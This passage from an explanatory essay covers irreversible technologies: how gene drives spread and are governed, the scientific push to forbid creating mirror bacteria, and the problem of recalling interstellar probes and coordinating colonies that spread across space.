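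Both viruses spread from animal to animal, whereas a gene drive spreads from parents to offspring. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one at random. A gene that an animal has in only one copy therefore reaches about half its offspring, and if it neither helps nor harms them, it stays about as common as it was. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that replaces the ordinary copy in the cells that become eggs or sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

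*Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* divides engineered drives into two categories. Suppression drives reduce or eliminate a population, for example by making females infertile. Modification drives spread a trait, such as an inability to carry malaria.

In the ideal case, the drive always copies itself and does its carriers no harm, and the animals mate at random. Let *q* be the starting share of gene copies without the drive. An offspring passes on an ordinary copy only if it inherited one from each parent, which has a chance of *q*² in the first generation. The share without the drive is therefore squared each generation, and after *n* generations it is *q* raised to the power 2ⁿ. If 1% of copies carry the drive at the start, that share is 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

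| Generations after release | Share of copies, ordinary gene | Share of copies, ideal drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 1% | 28% |
| 7 | 1% | 72% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 9 | 1% | 99% |

The size of the release has little effect on how long a drive takes to spread. While the drive is rare, its frequency doubles every generation, so starting with one copy in a million instead of one in a hundred delays it by only about 13 generations. Malaria mosquitoes in a warm climate can go through 13 generations in little more than a year. In humans, even the eight generations in the table would take about 200 years. A drive also needs a species that reproduces sexually, so it could not spread through bacteria in this way.

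Real drives sometimes fail to copy themselves, and they usually harm their carriers somewhat. If a drive copies itself with probability *P*, and its carriers leave *f* times as many offspring as other animals, a rare drive grows by a factor of *f*(1 + *P*) per generation. A drive that copies itself half the time and reduces its carriers' offspring by 10% still grows by 35% a generation (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35). It would keep growing as long as its carriers lost less than a third of their offspring.

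Resistance is a bigger obstacle. A failed copying attempt usually leaves the ordinary gene slightly changed, so the drive can no longer replace it. Animals with this resistant version avoid the drive's harmful effects and have more offspring, so the drive becomes common at first but then declines. The population doesn't return to what it was, because many animals now carry the resistant version instead of the original gene.

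### How many escaped animals it would take

Some scientists hoped that natural resistance would limit a gene drive's spread if animals carrying it escaped from a laboratory. Noble, Adlam and colleagues tested this in simulations in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018). In a population of 500, releasing ten animals with the half-effective drive described above almost guaranteed that the drive would take hold. More than half of the population would have to be resistant beforehand to keep the drive's average peak frequency below 10%.

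They then simulated five separate groups of 100 animals each and released 15 carriers into one of them. If on average one animal moved between groups every two generations, the drive was virtually certain to reach at least one more group. It stayed in the first group only when migration was extremely rare.

In species with large broods, an animal's reproductive success depends more on luck. Noble and colleagues estimate that seven malaria mosquitoes would count for about as much as one animal in the basic model. Ten animals in the model would then correspond to about seventy mosquitoes, and the escape of that many would still be a small accident for a laboratory that breeds thousands.

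The simulations leave out seasons, geography and competition with other species, and they cover only modification drives. A suppression drive might wipe out the local population before any carriers left, which would stop the drive from spreading further. Noble and colleagues still urge caution with both kinds. They think most laboratory drives would do little ecological damage, and worry more that an unauthorized release could turn the public against a technology that might save millions of lives.

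Even a small field trial of a gene drive that spreads by itself may turn out to be the release, so it is a poor way to learn about the drive. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive had wiped out caged mosquito populations within about a dozen generations, but they could not test its ecological effects in a cage.

### Drives that die out

*Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) brought the idea of modern gene drives to wide attention before anyone had built one, so that people could discuss it first. One use it suggested was against invasive species. Kevin Esvelt later called that suggestion a mistake.

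New Zealand announced in 2016 that it would eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050, and was reportedly considering gene drives. A drive that cleared rats from New Zealand could reach every country with rats if a few rats carrying it stowed away on ships. A drive that killed possums could destroy them in Australia, where they are native and protected. Somebody might also carry the animals abroad on purpose, as the farmers did with the virus. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) argues for designs that limit their own spread, and for open international discussion before anyone uses a drive without such limits.

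One such design is the daisy drive, which can copy itself only in animals that also carry a helper gene. Like an ordinary gene, the helper passes to half of a carrier's offspring. If carriers keep mating with wild animals, only one descendant in 128 still has the helper after seven generations, so the drive gradually stops spreading unless people release more animals.

Other designs spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, and shrink if they start below it. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) model several of these in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*. A handful of escaped animals would be too few to start the spread. People could also recall such a drive by releasing enough ordinary animals to push it below its threshold. If the threshold were 50%, for example, removing the drive from a region with a million carriers would take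 well over a million ordinary animals. That would be expensive, but mosquito factories already release similar numbers.

Self-limiting insects without a gene drive are already in use. In 2024 Djibouti began releasing the British company Oxitec's male mosquitoes, whose daughters die before adulthood, and researchers have announced a trial there in LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*. But malaria mosquitoes live in villages across rural Africa, and repeated releases in all of them would cost far more than releasing a self-spreading drive in a few. Noble and colleagues therefore think self-spreading drives suit malaria best, since the aim there is to change the species everywhere.

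### Why a second drive would not undo the first

Esvelt and colleagues also proposed reversal drives. If the first drive had an unwanted effect, scientists could release a second one to overwrite it and restore the lost trait. This might repair a harmful trait, but it could not return the population to its original genetic state, because the animals would carry the second drive's DNA in place of the first's. Animals that had never carried either drive could also inherit the second. The second drive might also fail to overwrite resistant versions of the gene.

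A second gene drive released to counter the first might not eliminate it. Michael Vella and colleagues found in a 2017 modeling study that the original drive, the countermeasure and ordinary genes could persist together, with the frequency of each rising and falling. The countermeasure would also take several generations to spread, during which the first drive could move into new areas. If the first drive had already wiped out a population, there would be no animals left for the second to repair.

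A reversal drive would be another irreversible release, and countries that had disagreed about the original drive might also disagree about whether to reverse it. One government might want to reverse a drive that its neighbor thought was working.

### What governments have agreed

Governments mostly discuss gene drives under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty with 196 members. The United States, where much of the research takes place, never ratified it. In a 2016 decision, *Synthetic biology*, the members noted that their earlier calls for precaution could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

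Campaigners wanted a moratorium. Members of the UN biodiversity convention were still divided over gene drives near the end of their 2018 conference in Egypt, particularly over whether to single out gene editing, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Gene editing divides UN biodiversity convention members* (2018). Instead of a ban, they agreed that governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientific assessment of that particular case and with measures to manage the risks. The decision also recognized that the free, prior and informed consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities might be warranted, but it did not give neighboring countries a veto.

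In 2022 the members set up an expert group to track new developments. The group assessed five topics, including gene drives, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the technology. In 2024 the members welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, called the guidance balanced and helpful in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024).

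By 2026 they disagreed about how much of this work to continue. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft sent to that year's conference, contained no moratorium on gene drives. It left open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to be cautious, and whether to set up a new expert group or declare one unnecessary. The conference, held in Yerevan, Armenia, adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of modified organisms before it ended on 31 October, according to the CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

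Conservationists had a similar argument in October 2025 at the congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and environmental groups. The members rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each proposal separately, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports. IUCN votes don't bind governments, but a moratorium would have made it harder for them to approve a release.

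These decisions guide governments in assessing a release before they approve it. They do much less to restrain a government that disagrees with them, or someone who releases an organism without asking for approval. The Convention's biosafety protocol requires a country to notify its neighbors if a modified organism is likely to cross the border and cause harm, but notice of a self-spreading drive would be useful only if it came before the release.

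### Malaria and the neighbors' consent

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, around 95% of them in Africa and most of them young children. The case for using gene drives against it is strong even if they might not work. If a drive had a 50% chance of cutting African deaths by 20%, each year of delay would lead to an expected 58,000 additional deaths. Rosen argues in *Mosquitoes are a choice*, an essay from September 2026, that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that the obstacle is a lack of courage.

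Others want more evidence first. African countries need it to weigh the benefits against the risks, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Another mosquito species might replace the one a drive removed, or the malaria parasite might adapt. A drive that worked for ten years and then failed could also do harm, because people who are seldom bitten lose their partial immunity and would be less protected than before if malaria returned.

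No government could take these risks for its own country alone. Malaria mosquitoes can travel hundreds of kilometers on the wind, and Burkina Faso, for example, borders six countries. A drive released there might eventually reach most of sub-Saharan Africa.

Requiring every affected country to agree would probably prevent any release. If 40 governments each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, there would be about a 13% chance that all of them agreed. If one refused, people in the other 39 would miss the benefits of a release. A majority vote, perhaps through the African Union, would stop one country from blocking a release, but a country that lost the vote could not keep the mosquitoes out.

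Countries that want a gene drive can have a grievance too. Mosquitoes that carry malaria cross borders, so a government that blocks a drive that would have worked leaves its neighbors exposed to a disease they could have ended. This weakens the argument that a country can reject a drive without its neighbors' consent, though it doesn't settle who should decide.

Target Malaria, a research group based largely at Imperial College London, tried to earn consent gradually. In Burkina Faso it began with modified mosquitoes that had no gene drive. In 2019, after years of discussions with residents, it released sterile males in one village. On 11 August 2025 it released a second strain, whose offspring were mostly male. National regulators had approved both releases. Later that month, after a campaign against the project, the military government ordered the group to stop all its work there and destroy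 its samples.

The halt worked because the mosquitoes would have died out anyway. If Target Malaria had released a self-spreading drive, the same order would have closed the laboratory but not stopped the drive from spreading in the wild and into countries whose governments might also have changed their minds. A gradual approach preserves each government's option to refuse, but it also means one government can undo a decade of preparation.

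### Why nobody has released one

No engineered gene drive is known to have reached the wild by late 2026. The SciDev.Net explainer *Malaria control*, published in November, still describes the research as nearing Africa. Scientists in Tanzania have modified local mosquitoes in a secure laboratory. Researchers at a national conference there in June called the technology promising, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

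One reason is that scientists have made effective drives in only a few species, and resistance could make a release fail after years of preparation. The researchers also know each other, depend on a small number of funders, and need governments and villages to trust them. In 2015, the year scientists built the first modern drives, researchers from competing laboratories jointly recommended safeguards for the work. An illegal release would probably end the career of whoever was responsible and might end the field.

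Private incentives matter at least as much. The farmers in Cromwell, New Zealand, needed only an infected rabbit and a kitchen blender to spread the disease, and they expected to save their pasture. Releasing a gene drive takes specialized skill, and a company could hardly make money from mosquitoes that spread for free. But if a cheap drive could kill a crop pest, farmers might have the same incentive to release it.

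Eleven years of restraint is encouraging but only weak evidence about the next eleven. Suppose 20 groups had each been able to release a drive for ten of those years, and each had a 0.35% chance of doing so in any year. There would be about an even chance of no release in that time, and an even chance of at least one in the following decade. The number of capable groups will probably grow as the methods become cheaper, and some of the new groups may not depend on the same funders or know the people who wrote the safeguards.

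## Mirror bacteria: agreeing not to build something before it is possible

Researchers recommended safeguards for gene drives in the year they built the first modern ones. With mirror bacteria, scientists have tried to agree much earlier. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that nobody should create these organisms, which they judged to be at least a decade away.

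Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which all of these molecules were reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once. It could only be made in a laboratory, which no one has done.

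### Why a reversed cell might be hard to stop

Alone in a dish, a mirror bacterium would behave much like an ordinary one. It would become dangerous when it met other living things, whose molecules recognize each other by shape. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to gloves: "My left glove won't fit my right hand."

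Immune systems detect bacteria mostly by molecules whose shapes fit their own, so they might barely detect a mirror bacterium, whose molecules are reversed. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) note that some human defenses don't depend on handedness and might still work. But Cooper and Sweere compare the likely effect to rare inherited disorders that each disable one part of the immune system. Two of these disorders cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and reversed molecules would probably evade more defenses than either disorder disables. Animals and plants also rely on recognizing shapes, so one species of mirror bacterium might infect many kinds of host.

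Outside a host, ordinary bacteria die mostly because viruses infect them or other microbes eat them. The viruses could not multiply in a mirror bacterium, and the microbes would struggle to digest it. But much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it would probably grow slowly on nutrients that have no handedness.

Mirror bacteria would therefore spread only if they multiplied faster than they died. Suppose that for every 100 ordinary bacteria in a pond, 100 new ones appear and 100 die each day, so their numbers stay the same. If mirror bacteria produced only 30 new cells per 100 each day but lost only 20, their numbers would double about every week. If they lost 40, they would die out. Nobody knows either rate, and a modest error in estimating one of them could change the forecast from a catastrophe to a failed invasion.

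If mirror bacteria spread, recalling them would be close to impossible, a problem Cooper and Sweere compare to ink dropped in water. Some existing antibiotics would probably kill them, but antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system, and nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

A secure laboratory would not remove the risk. Between 1975 and 2016, human actions exposed people to high-risk pathogens in roughly 70 known cases, most of them accidental. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could later remove that safeguard or build a version without it.

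### From a research goal to a warning

According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a group of scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. Funders still treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

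Experts had not looked closely at the danger. In 2010, *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens, and he first replied that they could not infect people, according to the forum post *biological risk from the mirror world*. He later signed the 2024 article.

The article had 38 authors, including scientists in China, India, Brazil, Europe and the United States. Among them were the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Kevin Esvelt, who had proposed modern gene drives. Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. Most were skeptical of the danger at first, but changed their minds while preparing a technical report of almost 300 pages.

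Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked governments not to permit research with that goal and funders not to pay for it. They wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of some ingredients. They proposed no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, and wanted most work on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue.

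Estimates of when mirror bacteria could be built vary. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps turn out to be difficult, and quotes Szostak as saying, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

### Many statements and few obligations

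Scientists and international bodies responded quickly. At a summit in 2025 marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the article's conclusions. Participants at a conference in Paris that year largely agreed that nobody should create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

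In February 2026, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* described mirror life as having few foreseeable benefits and a risk of catastrophic harm. That month, an American and a Chinese policy organization jointly stated that mirror organisms should never exist. In its brief *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board proposed a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them.

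None of these statements binds anyone. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, pointed out at a September 2025 workshop that UNESCO's proposed moratorium has no enforcement mechanism, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). No country appears to have passed a law against creating mirror life. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror bacterium that a member country built as a weapon, but not one that a scientist built out of curiosity or to make drugs. The convention also has no inspectors. A bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2026 would require security rules for DNA synthesis in general, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

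Funding rules come closest to an obligation. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, two American funders, have said they won't support research aimed at creating mirror organisms. A university laboratory that depends on grants has to take this seriously, but a government or a rich company can pay for its own research.

The scientific agreement may also be narrower than the number of statements suggests, because many of them trace back to the same people. Eleven of the article's 38 authors advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of the risks. The fund asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. It also provides staff for an international group drafting policy recommendations, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. Sweere works for the fund, Cooper was one of the 38, and the WHO document relies heavily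 on the article. If the original analysis contains a mistake, many of the bodies that endorsed it may have repeated it instead of catching it.

### What the critics dispute

Some scientists think the danger is too uncertain to justify a ban. In January 2025 the British government's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts, including two of the article's authors. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) records that reversed molecules might stop a bacterium from invading cells or causing disease in the usual ways, and that nobody knows whether this would outweigh its ability to hide from the immune system. At the National Academies workshop, some participants said evidence on the threat was lacking. One warned against judging the odds only from organisms that exist today, because the fossil record is full of ones that died out.

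Others object to the timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some researchers see little sense in raising alarms and calling for moratoriums before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. Their concern has a precedent. In 2016 the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment listed gene editing under weapons of mass destruction, and later assessments gradually dropped it.

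People can doubt the danger and still support the agreement. If a catastrophe would do a thousand times as much harm as mirror bacteria would do good, even a 1% chance of it makes the expected harm ten times the benefits. To reject the agreement, a critic would have to think that the chance is tiny or that the benefits are large.

The main practical benefit of mirror bacteria would be in manufacturing. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body and tend not to provoke the immune system, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs. Chemists can't yet produce some of the most promising ones in large quantities, but mirror bacteria in principle could. Adamala and colleagues reply that there are other ways to make the molecules. If they are right, an agreement not to build mirror bacteria would give up very little and keep open the option of building them later, though it would give up more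 if the other methods stay expensive.

A badly written ban could also stop useful work. The British experts thought that banning all research on mirror components could end promising work on drugs and materials. Charo pointed out that early bans on human cloning often covered laboratory work that had nothing to do with making babies, and that bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s often covered embryos too.

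Publicity also has risks. The virologist Michael Imperiale told the workshop that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people arguing publicly about experiments that give viruses new abilities stopped distinguishing dangerous experiments from routine ones. The same could happen if people called harmless mirror molecules "mirror life." *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments lead the communication, choose analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstandings.

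A public warning might also attract somebody who wants to do harm. It should deter a government that wants a weapon it can control, since the warning is that nobody could control a mirror bacterium. But it could appeal to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. They can't build a mirror bacterium today, so publicity adds little risk now, but the warning will still be public when the work is easier.

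Secrecy would probably not have worked either. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that the materials and skills are too widespread to keep secret, and that secrecy would make countries suspicious of each other.

### Where the line could go

Nearly everyone in the debate would allow individual mirror molecules, and most would forbid a mirror organism that can reproduce. They disagree about the steps in between. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Others at the National Academies workshop pointed out that large technical hurdles might remain between a mirror ribosome and a living cell, in which case banning the ribosome would give up useful research for little extra safety. The British experts suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA,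 which would be easier to check but could hamper research on storing data in long strands.

Barrett and Dannenberg's chip-buying game suggests that a clear line would help. "Nobody may create a mirror organism" is a clear rule, but it applies only at the last step, when a violation might already be irreversible. A rule that applied to earlier steps would be safer, but scientists would find more to dispute in it.

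A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* argues for a wide gap between where legitimate research stops and a working mirror bacterium. People who want to cause a catastrophe probably couldn't do all the research themselves, but they could finish what law-abiding scientists had nearly completed. Suppose the whole project would cost $500 million. If legitimate research stopped halfway, finishing would cost $250 million. If it stopped at 95%, finishing would cost $25 million, which many more groups could afford. The contributor accepts that a gap this wide might rule out some beneficial uses.

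Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists, so it would be hard to know whether anyone was close to making one. According to the British experts, today's disease monitoring would miss mirror bacteria because it recognizes only molecules of the natural handedness. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that it may now be possible to detect mirror life. Detection could help contain a very early leak, but it would not reveal a laboratory still working toward the first mirror cell.

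The people most likely to create mirror life may not be malicious. Kalra and colleagues list three reasons why somebody might try: they don't believe the warnings, they think they can contain the organism, or they expect it to make a controllable weapon. If the warnings are right, all three would be bad mistakes, so the unilateralist's curse closely fits this case. The obvious remedy is to share evidence, and Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States start with China. They also recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. This makes sense because a country would gain nothing from developing it, even by being first.

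### Why scientists could agree so early

Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Giving up the goal required relatively little sacrifice. Few groups could have pursued it seriously, and several of the leading scientists helped write the warning. No company sold a product that depended on mirror bacteria, and no army relied on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

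The harm would also reach whoever caused it. A country that released a gene drive might gain while its neighbors suffered, but no country could expect its own crops, animals and people to escape mirror bacteria. As in the earlier game, an actor that is sure it will share the permanent harm has no extra temptation to release the technology.

Scientists could also learn a lot without building anything dangerous, which eases the Collingridge dilemma. They have studied mirror molecules for decades and can test how immune cells respond to them. They have also found that a short piece of mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. But tests on separate molecules, however durable, can't settle whether a whole cell would thrive in the wild. Some critics want that evidence before they accept a ban, but only the experiment the ban would forbid could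 fully provide it.

### Whether the restraint would last

Most of the conditions that made agreement easy could change. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more people might try. If each group able to create it had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so within ten years would be about 0.5% with five groups and 39% with 500.

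AI could shorten the time until mirror bacteria can be built. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that experts expect AI to help overcome some of the current obstacles, although today's models make poor predictions about mirror molecules because there is little data to train them on. If an agreement relied on having at least ten years to settle the details, mirror bacteria could become possible before they were settled.

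Human gene editing shows that voluntary restraint can fail. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit advised against editing embryos to make babies until there was a "societal consensus", but they didn't say how to recognize one. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court sent him to prison. Charo thinks that closer cooperation between regulators, academies and professional societies might have stopped him. Other scientists largely kept to the norm afterward, but a single violation of an agreement on mirror bacteria might do irreversible harm.

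Commercial pressure could also grow if mirror drugs became a large business, because companies would want a cheap way to make them. According to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), some participants in the debate already see mirror organisms as "an alluring platform for manufacturing or medicine". Better chemical methods of making the drugs would remove the motive to use mirror organisms, but they would also make the parts of a mirror cell easier to produce. Governments that wanted companies to use those methods would therefore also have to control who could make or buy the largest components. A law to do this would be easier to pass before there was an industry to oppose it.

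## Interstellar probes and messages that cannot be called back

A spacecraft bound for another star would be moving away from everyone who might want to stop it, whereas a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory would still be on Earth, where people could at least try to contain it. Nothing travels faster than light, so neither a pursuing craft nor a radio signal is sure to reach the spacecraft in time.

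### How long a chase would take

Suppose a probe leaves Earth at half the speed of light, and a pursuer follows ten years later at 0.6 times the speed of light. The probe is then five light-years ahead, and the pursuer gains a tenth of a light-year on it every year. The pursuer catches up 50 years after its own launch, 30 light-years from Earth. More generally, if the probe travels at speed *u* and the pursuer at speed *v*, both as fractions of the speed of light, and the probe has a head start of *h* years, the chase takes

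*t* = *uh*/(*v* − *u*)

years. At equal speeds it never ends. If the probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, even a radio signal sent ten years later needs 990 years to reach it.

The pursuer may also catch up too late. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so the half-speed probe would get there before the pursuer had left Earth. If the probe could build copies of itself there, catching the original would no longer be enough. A radio signal would reach the probe sooner than a pursuer, but it would work only if the builders had given the probe a way to take orders, which people fleeing Earth probably wouldn't do.

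Slow departures are easier to reverse because faster craft can catch up later. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, has taken 49 years to get about one light-day from Earth. A craft traveling at 1% of the speed of light would catch it in just over three months. Later craft could also overtake early expeditions to other stars. Departure becomes irreversible as probes approach the speed of light, because nobody can count on building a much faster pursuer.

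### Cheap launches

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. In the plan, automated factories dismantle the planet Mercury over about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the sun. The collectors power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself, and most also carry a much larger mass of fuel for slowing down.

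| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

The plan needs a huge number of probes, but each would take few resources to build. Only one probe needs to arrive safely in each galaxy, since it could build more. If a government stopped all but one in a million of the 231 million slowest probes, about 231 would still get away.

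These figures depend on machines that nobody knows how to build. If each one weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the half-speed launches would take 938 years of the collectors' output. Armstrong and Sandberg also warn that ten times as much coarse dust between galaxies would make it hard to travel beyond the nearest galaxies.

If launches became cheap, a small group could afford a few. Armstrong and Sandberg think some groups would want to spread what they value and others would want to escape a government. Because the universe is expanding, a group that left fast enough for a distant galaxy might be permanently out of reach by the time anyone knew which way it had gone. It could expect to escape the harm it caused and any punishment, so it would have little reason to hold back.

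### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models what might happen if many independent groups spread through space. Colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" toward other stars. Whoever reaches a star first gets it, because nobody can enforce ownership from light-years away.

Suppose that one in 100 of the seeds a colony launches survives the trip, and that all the target stars are free. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies on average. A rival that launches as soon as it has 100 seeds founds only one, but its seeds arrive earlier. After enough generations, colonists who launch this early make up the whole leading edge, and each colony there founds only one other on average. Colonists who stay longer to build something pleasant fall behind, and others take the next stars first.

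This outcome requires colonists to want different things, act independently and compete for a long time. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that how people's descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". Shulman worries that competing colonists would use almost all the resources within reach to go faster, when an orderly expansion could support vast numbers of good lives. That is one reason he wants a singleton to form before people disperse.

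The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why coordinating later might be hard. In the earlier version, a country that broke an agreement lost the other's cooperation after one year. If the other side's response takes *L* years to arrive, the violator gets 5 points a year until then and 1 a year afterward. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if *δ*ᴸ is at least 0.5. With *δ* = 0.9, the response has to arrive within six years. A response to news from the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would take at least 8.4 years. Colonists who cared a little more about the future could still cooperate at that distance. For an agreement with the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, they would have to discount the future by less than one part in seven million a year.

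Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that competition would change colonists as much as Hanson expects. Crossing the galaxy in hops of ten light-years would take about 10,000 generations of colonies. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of a lasting change in values, at least one change would be almost certain. If probes flew straight to their targets, most colonies would be only two or three steps from the original culture, and the chance would be 0.3% at most. *Space races* adds that this would not be the fastest way to expand, so competition could still push settlers toward other strategies.

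The waste might also be small. If launching probes takes only the energy a star emits in hours, colonists who use the rest to live well may lose very little speed. Fewer would then have a reason to burn everything, though those who wanted to go as fast as possible still might.

### Whether to forbid departure

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonization. If that government had limited population growth, economic competition and changes in people's values, independent colonies could drop those limits and eventually outcompete the people who kept them. Distance would make colonies hard to supervise, and a single colony that escaped control for long enough could undo the government's success in controlling all the others.

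To enforce the ban, a government might itself have to expand across most of the universe, even if it had no use for the territory. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the best way to stop people from escaping would be to reach the other galaxies first and station "police probes" there.

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that nobody should set out for other stars until people know how to govern a galaxy. Stone worries about disasters that could spread between stars. The most extreme is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone's sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that 100 billion settled star systems would face as much of this risk in one century as a single system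 would in 100 billion centuries. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off a disaster in a given century, the chance for the whole galaxy would be about 10%.

One commenter on Stone's first post hoped that fast probes flying in opposite directions would at least save part of civilization. Another replied that speeds near that of light don't simply add up. Two probes that each leave Earth at 0.7 times the speed of light travel at 0.94 times that speed relative to each other, not 1.4. A disaster spreading from one at the speed of light could still reach the other, unless the expansion of the universe had separated them first.

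Nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible, let alone whether anyone could cause it. Stone also concedes that advanced civilizations might agree on moral questions, or at least on not destroying the universe. If they did, the number of colonies would matter much less. In a sequel, Stone considers limiting the resources that each colony controls, keeping colonies alike, or having fewer of them, but doesn't choose among these plans.

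A ban could itself become permanent. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson calls a stable, restrictive world government the biggest long-run obstacle to reaching the stars. Once there was nothing left to invent, such a government would only have to stay in control, without adapting to anything new. Hanson accepts that free colonization has a downside too, since Earth might soon have to compete with the colonists' strange and powerful descendants.

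A government would find it hard to maintain a ban for as long as Hanson fears. He estimates that Earth can support advanced life for about another half a billion years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a government would need a yearly chance of losing control of about one in 700 million. But even a ban that lasted only a million years would be a disaster for anyone living under an oppressive government.

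A short delay would lose very little by comparison. The expansion of the universe carries roughly one in every five billion reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so waiting 1,000 years would lose about one in five million. Waiting would have a large option value if people could learn to govern colonies in that time and whoever enforced the ban would later lift it.

### Distance, war and rules that travel

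Distance might make colonies safer from each other. If a fleet traveled 50 light-years at half the speed of light, the defenders could see it leave 50 years before it arrived. But at 99% of the speed of light they would have only about six months' warning. Whether attack or defense would be easier also depends on weapons that nobody has invented.

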